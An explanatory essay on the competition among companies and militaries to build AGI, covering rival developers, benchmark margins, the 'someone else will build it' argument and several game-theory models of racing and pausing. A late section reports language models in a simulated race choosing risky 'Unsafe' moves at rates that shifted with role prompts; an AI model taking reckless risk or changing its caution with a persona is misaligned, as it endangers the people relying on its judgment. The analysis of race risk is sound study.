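# The race to build AGI among technology companies and militaries, and how far one project can influence it

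## Who is trying to build AGI, and what one project could influence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. A small group of companies, most of them in the United States and China, is trying to build it. Governments finance some of these companies, buy from them, regulate them and worry about foreign ones. Executives and officials on every side say they cannot stop because pausing would give the lead to a less careful company or a rival country. Their argument depends on the claim that no single project can control what the others do. That is largely a factual claim, and there is evidence on it because companies and states have tried several times to change their rivals' course.

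### The terms

Developers define AGI in different ways. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) has no agreed definition, but its editors found that most contributors meant roughly the same thing: a system that does a wide range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy. Current products fall short of that. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

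Here, a project is any single company, state programme or other organisation trying to build AGI. A frontier model is a model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. A project's lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's current capability.

A decisive strategic advantage, a term popularised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a technological lead large enough to dominate all rivals. If AGI confers one, second place is worth very little. James Fearon, a contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that it does, at least between nuclear powers. He thinks a state with AGI still could not count on destroying a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons in one strike, or on stopping all of them in flight. Nobody can test such a plan in the real world, and the defender can use decoys, randomise, cut its systems off from networks or deliver its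 weapons some other way. Karl Mueller, another contributor, adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain such an advantage may still attack to prevent it.

Race dynamics are the ways each competitor's speed and caution depend on what it expects the others to do. The worst case is a race to the bottom, in which each side cuts safety to avoid falling behind. For example, two taxi firms on the same airport route might both service their brakes every month. One firm switches to every third month and cuts its fare by a pound. Passengers can compare fares but not brake pads, so they switch to the cheaper firm, and the second firm cuts its servicing and its fare to match. The passengers then split between the firms as before, but every car on the route has worse brakes. Neither owner wanted this, but neither could have prevented it alone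 without losing customers.

Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that commercial AI already works this way, with rivalry rewarding companies for cutting corners on safety and security, which does more damage as systems grow more capable. Sarah Kreps is more worried about the long, murky period before AGI, when states cannot tell how far their rivals have got and may miscalculate. She thinks a faster, more open race could be more stable. A successful slowdown would therefore remove the pressure Brundage describes, but it might prolong the period Kreps considers dangerous.

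### The competitors

The five American companies competing at or near the frontier are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), Meta (the owner of Facebook) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). The leading Chinese developers are Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai release major models as open-weight, meaning that anyone may download the trained parameters and run them.

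The Chinese companies have far less hardware. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the American share of the world's AI computing power installed since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%.

### What governments and armed forces do

States take part in this competition as funders, customers, regulators and would-be builders. These roles conflict, since a defence ministry in a hurry to get the best model has little reason to welcome a regulator who slows down its supplier.

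Private investors and technology companies' profits pay for most American frontier models, so the state is a smaller funder than talk of an arms race suggests. Some state money does reach the field, for example through MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that is a partner in the Stargate venture. OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate in 2025 with a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres by 2029. China's government backs its AI industry more directly, and its policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to move civilian technology into the armed forces.

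Armed forces buy a good deal of AI for office work. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the Pentagon has its own versions of ChatGPT and Grok for sensitive but unclassified information, and that most military work at that level is paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. Claude has also run on classified systems. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that it works there more like a chatbot than an autonomous agent and isn't connected to anything that could fire a weapon. In May 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, the Pentagon divided its classified AI work among eight other companies. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, had concluded that "it's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". It is hard for one company to influence a buyer with eight suppliers. The Chinese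 military also buys from the private sector. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in 2021 that most of the military's AI suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010.

Regulation can slow a project or speed it up, and the United States has used it for both. It restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and in 2025 it began loosening domestic rules to speed up its own companies. In 2026 it labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation it typically reserves for foreign adversaries.

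No military publicly trains a frontier model of its own, as far as the reporting cited here shows, though a secret programme is possible and outsiders can see less of the Chinese armed forces than of the American ones. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) describes the department as working to develop alternatives to Anthropic's tools, but these are commercial products that it would install, not models that it would train. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, spoke of bringing several language models into "government-owned environments", which means running them on government systems. The candidates were OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok, according to eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute*.

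### How close the field is

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between then and June 2026, another 17 models held first place, for a median of about seven weeks each. Of these 17, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, which overstates the turnover between companies. Epoch counts models, so a change at the top can be between two models from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024 until o1 passed it, so OpenAI held first place for 194 days in a row. Epoch also counts any rise in the top score, however small, as a change of leader, and notes that several leads would lengthen moderately if it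 counted only statistically significant changes.

The margins are the better evidence of closeness. These are Epoch's scores for leading models from the five American companies in the first half of 2026:

| Company | Model | Release | Score | Epoch's uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.3 | 158.4–170.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 161.0 | 158.2–169.2 |
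| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 155.1 | 152.5–163.0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April | 154.6 | 151.1–162.4 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 17 April | 148.9 | 146.2–155.3 |

OpenAI and Anthropic are less than a third of a point apart, and the uncertainty on each score is more than ten points. Google and Meta are half a point apart. American companies do not all rank above Chinese ones, since Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2, higher than xAI's model.

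The leading companies were still close in November 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within nine days, according to the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index, 5 points above the previous record. It also leads the index from the testing company Artificial Analysis with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 60.

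Which model ranks first also depends on what is tested. When the earlier GPT-6 Astra topped Epoch's overall index, it set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, as Lee showed in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on work such as chip design, law and biology, and GPT-6.2 Astra outperformed Fable 5.2.

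Open-weight developers are behind the companies that sell access to closed models. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag is longer in some fields, including cyber capabilities, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months.

All this leaves the leader little room to delay a release for safety. A developer that is 352 days ahead can hold a finished model back for six months of safety tests and still release first, but a seven-week lead is too short for that. The leader's customers can also switch to a competitor. Anthropic cut the price of its flagship model to $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $40 per million of output, and eight days later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price.

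Competitive pressure has limits. A company that loses first place can still compete. OpenAI was second on the Artificial Analysis index in November, but at most price levels one of its models gave the best score for the money. Indexes also rank only released models, and a company may have a stronger one that it has not released. A lead can also be longer in one use than overall. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) cites unnamed insiders who thought that ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok might need months to come close to Claude for warfare.

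A small lead could also grow. If AI systems take over the work of building more capable AI systems (recursive self-improvement), the project with the best model might increase its lead. Fable 5.2 scored higher than the trend before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI's contribution to AI research may be speeding up progress, but they call the score just one data point, which is too little to show that any project is increasing its lead.

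### "If we do not build it, someone else will"

Because the race is close, people building AGI often argue that it is coming whatever they do, since several capable rivals are also working on it. They argue that the only effect of stopping would be to let people they trust less get there first.

The argument that others would build AGI anyway combines several claims, and some could be true even if the rest are false. It depends on whether other developers would build AGI if one project didn't, how much later they would do it, and whether that project's own work changes their speed.

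The answer to the first question depends on who "we" are. If any one of the nine developers named above stopped, eight would remain, so for a single company in 2026 the answer is very probably yes. That answer is less obvious for a company that had the field nearly to itself, or for a state that controls something every developer needs, such as advanced chips. If a rule bound all developers at once, there might be no one else to build AGI.

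A yes to the first question doesn't settle when AGI will be built, and a delay may matter a good deal if safety researchers or legislators can use the extra time. Cyber capabilities give a small example. OpenAI restricts its GPT-6 Cyber model, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, to approved security customers. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is free to download, and in Epoch's offline tests it built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 had the easier task, because it worked backwards from fixes that Firefox's developers had already published. The comparison still suggests that when one company holds back and others keep going, the delay lasts months.

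Rivals react to what the leader does, but people who use the argument tend to skip the third question and treat the rivals' timetable as fixed. If the leader stops, a follower may slow down because it can no longer copy the leader's ideas, or because nobody is chasing it any more. Or it may hire the leader's researchers, win over its customers and speed up.

A little arithmetic shows how the second and third questions fit together. Take one leader and one follower. Let *L* be the lead, and let *R* be the number of months that the leader's exit adds to the follower's timetable (negative if the follower speeds up). The leader's exit then delays AGI by

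delay = *L* + *R*.

If a project with a two-month lead quits and there is no reaction, AGI is delayed by two months. If the follower had been relying on the leader's published work and now needs three more months, the delay is five months. If the follower hires the leader's staff and gains a month, the delay is only one month. If it gains more than two months, AGI arrives sooner than if the leader had continued. When *L* was close to a year, *R* would have had to be very large to matter as much. When leads are only weeks long, *R* can easily exceed *L*, so the third question matters most.

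The same sum works for a project that enters the race. A newcomer that never takes first place has no lead to give up, so it can affect the date of AGI only through *R*, by making the others hurry or giving them reason to take more care. OpenAI began as a newcomer in 2015. Its founding is the earliest of seven attempts to change what rivals do. These attempts range from setting an example and refusing a customer to asking for binding rules, and we can judge each by the same three questions.

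## What game-theory models say about one competitor's choice

Researchers use game theory to try to explain the value of *R*, the follower's reaction in the sum *L* + *R*. Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses, and it has been used to model the AI race since at least 2013. Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether one project's restraint can spread to its rivals, mostly because they assume different payoffs.

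Take two projects that each choose, at the same moment, either to develop carefully or to rush. In the tables below, each cell gives Project 1's payoff and then Project 2's, and a higher number is better. This is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Project 2 is careful | Project 2 rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Project 1 is careful** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Project 1 rushes** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If Project 2 is careful, Project 1 gets a payoff of 7 by rushing and 6 by taking care. If Project 2 rushes, Project 1 gets 5 by rushing and 3 by taking care. Project 1 does better by rushing in both cases, and so does Project 2, so both rush and get 5 when they could have had 6 by both taking care. If only one project holds back, its payoff drops from 5 to 3, while its rival's rises from 5 to 7, so the rival has no reason to copy it.

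A few changed numbers produce an assurance game, which game theorists also call a stag hunt:

| | Project 2 is careful | Project 2 rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Project 1 is careful** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Project 1 rushes** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

Rushing is still the best response to a rival that rushes, but being careful is now the best response to a careful rival. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither side gains by changing course alone. In one, both sides are careful, and in the other, both rush. One side's restraint can succeed if the other side expects it.

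But a project needs a fair amount of trust in its rival to choose care. If Project 1 thinks its rival will be careful with probability *q*, taking care is worth 6*q* + 1(1 − *q*) and rushing is worth 5*q* + 3(1 − *q*), so care is the better choice only when *q* is above two-thirds. A project that puts the odds at fifty-fifty should rush, even though it would much prefer that both projects take care.

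### How a close rival erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams differ in capability and each chooses a level of safety, rather than only whether to take precautions. A team's capability *c*, between 0 and a maximum μ, is how fast it could build transformative AI with no precautions. The team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Precautions slow the work, so the team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

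If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and every loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. An enmity of 0.4 means a team regards a rival's safe victory as 40% as bad as a disaster.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate the solution for teams that know each other's capabilities. Call the top team's lead in capability over the runner-up Δ. The winner's safety level is then

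*s* = Δ / *e*,

or 1 if the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

Say the leader's capability is 0.5, the runner-up's is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. The leader sets its safety at 0.4, which gives it a score of 0.1 and leaves a 60% chance of disaster. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, and winning would then be worth less than 0.2 to it. Losing is worth 0.2, so it has no reason to make the cut. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, its score would be zero. The runner-up could then win with a safety level just under 0.3, and winning would be worth just under 0.3 to it, compared with 0.25 for losing. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that gives the runner-up no reason to overtake it.

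In this version of the model, only the nearest rival affects how safe the leader can be. The leader can be safer if the runner-up leaves the race, but nothing changes if a team further back leaves.

More teams make the race more dangerous on average, because the gap between the best two tends to shrink. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every capability between 0 and μ is equally likely. With *n* teams and a μ no larger than *e*, the average risk of disaster is 1 − μ / (*e*(*n* + 1)), and a similar formula covers larger values of μ. Some illustrative values:

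| Maximum capability μ | Enmity *e* | Risk with 2 teams | Risk with 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 83% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 42% | 67% |

These are not forecasts, since nobody has measured μ or *e* for real companies. The important result is the pattern described in the abstract of *Racing to the precipice*, that extra teams and extra enmity both add danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

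Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information about capabilities increases the risk. If no team knows any capability, including its own, every team picks the same safety level, μ / (*en*). With two teams, a μ of 0.5 and an enmity of 1, the risk is 75%, against 83% when every team knows every capability. Teams that learn they are nearly tied cut almost all their precautions, and leaders that learn they are far ahead don't add enough to make up for it.

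Of the model's parameters, enmity is the one competitors could deliberately change. Bova and colleagues studied a "windfall clause", a pledge by AI firms to give away a share of any enormous profits. Suppose firms pledge half of those profits to causes with a "donation enmity" of 0.4, meaning that seeing the money go there is 40% as bad as a disaster. In the example above, effective enmity then falls from 0.5 to about 0.31, and the risk of disaster falls from 60% to 36%. But the clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so no project can bring about this result alone.

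### The condition for a prisoner's dilemma

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose how much safety to cut. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) returned to a simple choice between two strategies in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, an American policy research organisation. Two countries each pick a baseline or an accelerated programme. The country that reaches AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for the added risk of catastrophe. If both choose the same strategy, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the other still gets there first with probability *x*, which is below one half.

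Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and costs it *c*. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

When *c* exceeds the left side, the game becomes what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, and its payoffs follow the same order as in the assurance table above. Both tables come from this formula. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the left side is 2, so *c* = 1 produces the prisoner's dilemma and *c* = 3 produces the assurance game.

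The formula also implies that a country does better by being careful when the probability that its rival will be careful exceeds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) / *c*. That threshold is two-thirds when *c* is 3 and one-tenth when *c* is 20. A government that fears AGI more needs less trust in its rival, but it always needs some. Once the rival accelerates, both countries incur *c* whatever the other country does, so being careful only lowers that country's chance of being first.

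Abraham and colleagues then let the game run over many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and the countries collect ordinary returns from their AI industries instead: *C* each if both are careful, and *F* for a country that accelerates alone. If each country sticks to one strategy, mutual care is stable when

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

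In the prisoner's dilemma above, the term in square brackets equals 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, a careful country needs to earn only 0.11 more per round than it would by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it needs to earn 1 more. So restraint is easiest to sustain while AGI looks distant, which is also when restraint seems least urgent. Countries that can react to past moves can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other side ever cheats, but this works only if they can detect cheating.

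The weakest assumption is that both countries bear all of *c* when either one accelerates. The model doesn't reduce *c* even if the careful country builds AGI first.

### A moratorium between two states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues that has not been peer reviewed, drops that assumption. It models two states, a "frontrunner" and a "laggard", competing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically relevant work. Each state either races or pauses. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and zero if the winner paused. A state's payoff is 1 for a safe win, 1 − *W* for a safe loss (where *W* is the winner's advantage) and −*C* for a catastrophe, where *C* can be larger than 1.

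Because the winner's own caution now counts, a state may want to pause even while its rival races. Take equally capable states, a winner-takes-all prize (*W* = 1) and little luck in who wins. By Roussel and colleagues' equations, pausing is the best reply to a pausing rival once *C* exceeds about 1.6. It is the best reply to a racing rival once *C* exceeds about 8.9. Three of their four "worlds" follow:

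- **Preemption** (*C* below 1.6): both states race.
- **Trust** (between 1.6 and 8.9): both pause or both race, depending on what each expects.
- **Safe Harmony** (above 8.9): both pause, whatever they expect.

The remaining world, called Subversion, arises only when one state is more capable than the other. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. It then prefers to pause, even if the laggard races, once *C* is above about 1.4. The laggard still prefers to race against a pausing leader until *C* reaches about 3.6. Between those values, only the leader pauses, and its chance of winning falls to 62%. Pausing is in the leader's own interest and reduces the danger, but it doesn't get the laggard to pause too.

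A smaller prize makes a pause easier. With *W* at 0.7, the threshold for pausing against a racing rival falls from 8.9 to 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty has a stronger effect, lowering the same threshold to about 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe this as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but one state always wins in their equations, so the variable measures how much luck decides the race. Their "pause" resembles very careful development more than a ban, because a paused state can still win.

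Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have come to see loss of control as more harmful since 2023, citing open letters, opinion polls and the new government AI safety institutes. They concede that the room for a moratorium still looks limited. Polls and institutes show that concern has grown, but they can't show whether a government puts *C* at 1 or 9.

### Racing and pacing over time

In all these models, competitors choose between care and speed either in advance or in fixed rounds. Real companies can speed up or slow down at any time and watch what happens. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, models this situation. It followed calls from several AI executives for slower development.

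In one model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the capability frontier is the capability of the leading firm. A safety threshold marks how much capability existing safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than racing. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and would end both firms' profits for good. The hazard rate, λ, is the chance of disaster per unit of time, and it stays the same or rises as the frontier gets further above the threshold. If the frontier is already above the threshold, pausing doesn't end the danger until the threshold catches up.

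Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits grow at rate *a* with its own capability and shrink at rate *b* with its rival's, where *a* is larger than *b*. Firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

"Joint racing" means that both firms go at full speed forever. "Joint pacing" means that both keep exactly level with the safety threshold. Starting level with each other and with the threshold, and with a constant hazard above it, each firm's payoff per unit of its current profit is

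joint pacing = 1 / (*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*))

joint racing = 1 / (*r* − (*a* − *b*) + λ).

With *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.3, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.3, pacing is worth 1 / (0.3 − 0.1) = 5. At a hazard of 0.05, racing is worth 1 / (0.1 + 0.05) = 6.67, so both firms are better off racing. At a hazard of 0.2, racing is worth 3.33, which is less than pacing. The two payoffs are equal at a hazard of λ = (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) = 0.1.

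This compares what the firms get if they move together. It doesn't yet show what either firm will do, because an equilibrium has the further condition that neither can gain by breaking away. Fudenberg and Koh find that there are two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) and (1 − *g*)*a*, which are 0.1 and 0.25 in this example. They divide the possibilities into three regions:

| Hazard λ | Joint racing | Joint pacing | Equilibrium |
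|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.67 | 5 | Only racing |
| 0.2 | 3.33 | 5 | Both racing and pacing |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 5 | Only pacing |

The middle region exists because a firm gives up more profit by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival. At a hazard of 0.2, a firm that gives up one unit of capability avoids 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 units of accumulated hazard. If it does so alone, it gives up 0.5 in (logarithmic) profit, which is more than the 0.4 it avoids. If both firms give up a unit, each also avoids losing 0.3 to its rival's progress, so the net sacrifice is only 0.2 and the slowdown is worthwhile.

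When the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing the same value, and the same cutoffs apply. The table covers strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions. Their stronger result is that low risk forces firms to race forever even when they can react to the whole history of play. It requires *r* + λ to exceed (*a*² + *b*²) / (*a* − *b*). In this example that bound is 1.7 and *r* + λ is only 0.35 at the low hazard, so the stronger result doesn't apply.

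In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the follower races until it draws level, and the leader waits if it chooses to accommodate the follower. In one of their examples, the leader starts exactly on the safety threshold with a small lead. If the follower will pace once it has caught up, the leader's slowdown makes both firms permanently safe. If the follower will race regardless, the leader gets a payoff of 0.3396 from slowing down until the follower catches up and 0.3448 from racing at once. The leader therefore races, although the difference is only about 1.5%. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, waiting lowers the leader's payoff so much that it races forever even under the pacing strategy.

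A single project can also influence the outcome through safety research. In the example with a constant hazard, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 0.04 and 0.1, so a hazard of 0.2 now falls in the region where only pacing is an equilibrium. This suggests that a project could change its rivals' incentives by publishing useful safety research, without slowing down first. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can still be an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

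### Hidden progress

Fudenberg and Koh also account for unreleased models by assuming that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a lag *L*. A firm that secretly abandons pacing can race for that long before its rival responds, building a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) that the rival can't close if both race from then on. A longer lag therefore increases the gain from cheating.

With a hazard of 0.2 in the example above, firms can sustain pacing if the lag is at most about 4.6 units of time. At a hazard of 0.12, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, the limit falls to about 0.7. Firms can't sustain pacing at any lag when the hazard is below 0.1, but the lag doesn't matter once the hazard is above 0.25. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator who works inside the company.

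Armstrong and colleagues found that information raises the risk, which seems to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's result, but the two models differ in timing. Armstrong's teams choose once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they learn, and a firm that expects a response has less reason to cheat. Transparency helps when firms have time to react to it, which they may no longer have in the last weeks before a decisive breakthrough.

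### What the pacing result depends on

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profit. A firm that also cared about harm to others would pace more readily, so the result is conservative in this respect. Most of the model's other simplifications make pacing look easier than it is. The model has two firms, but at least nine companies are building frontier AI models, and any of them could break the arrangement. In the extension with hidden progress, an AI model is harmless until its owner releases it. The firms also agree on where the safety threshold lies and how fast the hazard rises beyond it.

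The assumption that competitors agree on the hazard may matter most. A firm that puts the hazard at 0.05 will race against a rival that puts it at 0.2, even if the two trust each other. Persuading a competitor that the danger is real could therefore do more than slowing down to set an example.

### Does the winner take all?

Many people who say "if we do not build it, someone else will" assume that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The researcher Katja Grace and the 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* deny that the payoffs have that shape. RAND's condition shows what such a denial requires: the shared cost *c* must exceed the gain from moving faster. That is plausible if rushed AGI could kill or disempower the people who built it, because coming first is then worth little. On this view competitors are closer to an assurance game, and telling each other that they are trapped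 in a dilemma makes them less likely to find the better outcome. (A related argument holds that a national race for AGI would defeat its own purpose.)

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) gives the reply of those who think the winner takes all. In its model, the first project to deploy AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage, the runner-up gets roughly nothing, and a catastrophe would hit both equally. A project that expects its rival to deploy soon faces a catastrophe whether it waits or deploys first, but it can gain the advantage only if it deploys first. Because the harm from a catastrophe is the same in both cases, increasing it does not change the project's choice.

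Tan calls the result a "suicide region", the conditions under which each side deploys even though the expected value of deploying is negative. The region grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse, because more deployments have negative expected value and still nobody is deterred. He also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, a claim that the slowdowns of 2026 partly tested. He proposes making developers liable for the damage or sharing the prize, and the second proposal is similar to Bova and colleagues' windfall clause.

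Tan replies to Abraham and colleagues, arguing that their model describes a choice made before the race begins, while his describes a race already under way, in which the opponent's acceleration is a given. The distinction is fair, but the two sides share a lot, since *c* also drops out of RAND's formula once the rival has accelerated. They mainly disagree about *q*, the chance that the rival will hold back. If *q* is even one in ten, a large enough catastrophe makes restraint the better choice, but if *q* is zero, no catastrophe does, however large.

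The cancellation also requires the catastrophe to be equally likely no matter who deploys AGI or how carefully they do it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a careful winner is safe, and a state will pause even while its rival races if it fears catastrophe enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, as in Tan's, the disaster hits both firms equally, but racing stops being an equilibrium at high hazards because a leader that slows down makes the frontier less dangerous. A company that claims to be safer than its rivals can't consistently use Tan's argument, since it believes the odds of catastrophe depend on who builds AGI and how.

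The remaining factor is the size of the prize. If second place is worth nothing, *A* − *B* is as large as it can be, and a prisoner's dilemma is more likely. James Fearon doubts that AGI could disarm a nuclear power, which suggests that second place would still be worth something, at least for states. A company may have more to fear from losing, but the runner-up in today's market still has customers and revenue. The evidence so far fits a large advantage for the winner better than a total one, so an assurance game is at least possible, though the evidence doesn't show that competitors trust each other enough to cooperate in one.

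### People and language models in a simulated race

Laboratory experiments can show how players behave when caution slows them down, though the stakes are tiny. They build on a model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), in which developers copy whichever strategy has been earning the most. Unsafe developers work *s* times as fast as safe ones but risk a setback that wipes out their own gains. In a short race for a big prize, safe behaviour is better for the group when the setback risk is above 1 − 1/*s*, but it spreads by itself only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe developers work 50% faster, those thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between the two thresholds, the group would be better off developing safely but drifts towards unsafe development.

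Domingos and Han turned this into a game for people, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with language models. In every round, two players secretly choose Safe, which moves them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moves them 1.5 steps and also earns them more immediately. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied players split them. The winner may then lose everything, and the risk depends on how often they chose Unsafe. For a player who always chose Unsafe, the risk is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

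If each player sticks to Safe or to Unsafe for an average race of nine rounds, two Safe players in the 60% version expect 59 points each, and two Unsafe players expect 27 each. A lone Unsafe player expects 49, and its Safe opponent expects 5. This is an assurance game, in which each player does best by matching the other, and Safe is the better choice only for a player who is at least 68% sure that the opponent will play Safe. The 90% version is also an assurance game, but 3% confidence is enough. An evolutionary model accordingly predicts that Unsafe choices will fall from 98% in the 60% version to about 2% in the 90% version.

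The 341 human participants did not behave this way. They chose Unsafe 56% of the time over the first five rounds, and Domingos and Han found no clear difference between the 60% and 90% versions. The opponent's last move predicted a person's next move much better than the version did. It carried 48% of the weight in Pham and colleagues' predictive model, which also used the player's own last move, the gap between the players, the risk and the round. People tended to answer Unsafe with Unsafe, and they took more risks when they were behind. These patterns come from exploratory analysis and are only suggestive, but they are more consistent with players responding to each other than with rushing always being best.

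Language models differed far more from one another. Pham and colleagues collected 60 sequences of play from each of seven models. The share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. Each model's play mostly stayed within a narrow style, while the human players covered almost the whole range from cautious to reckless.

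The models' choices also changed with the wording of their instructions. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when in the lead. When Pham and colleagues told it that it was playing a risk-loving executive, the rate rose to 63%. It also isn't clear that models always understand the game. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Pham and colleagues ran that full test on Qwen alone, so the larger models may well do better. A government that used language models to simulate an AI race could still get a different answer by changing the model or a sentence of the prompt.

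The experiments have a more basic limit when applied to the dispute over whether the winner takes all. The setback in this game hits only the winner, and the loser keeps whatever it has earned. The game therefore leaves out the danger that Grace and Tan disagree about, which is that one player's recklessness could ruin another.

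## OpenAI's founding as a rival to Google

In 2015 Google was the obvious favourite to build AGI. It had more money and computing power than any university or start-up, and in 2014 it had bought DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010 to build general AI. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email, which later became evidence in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

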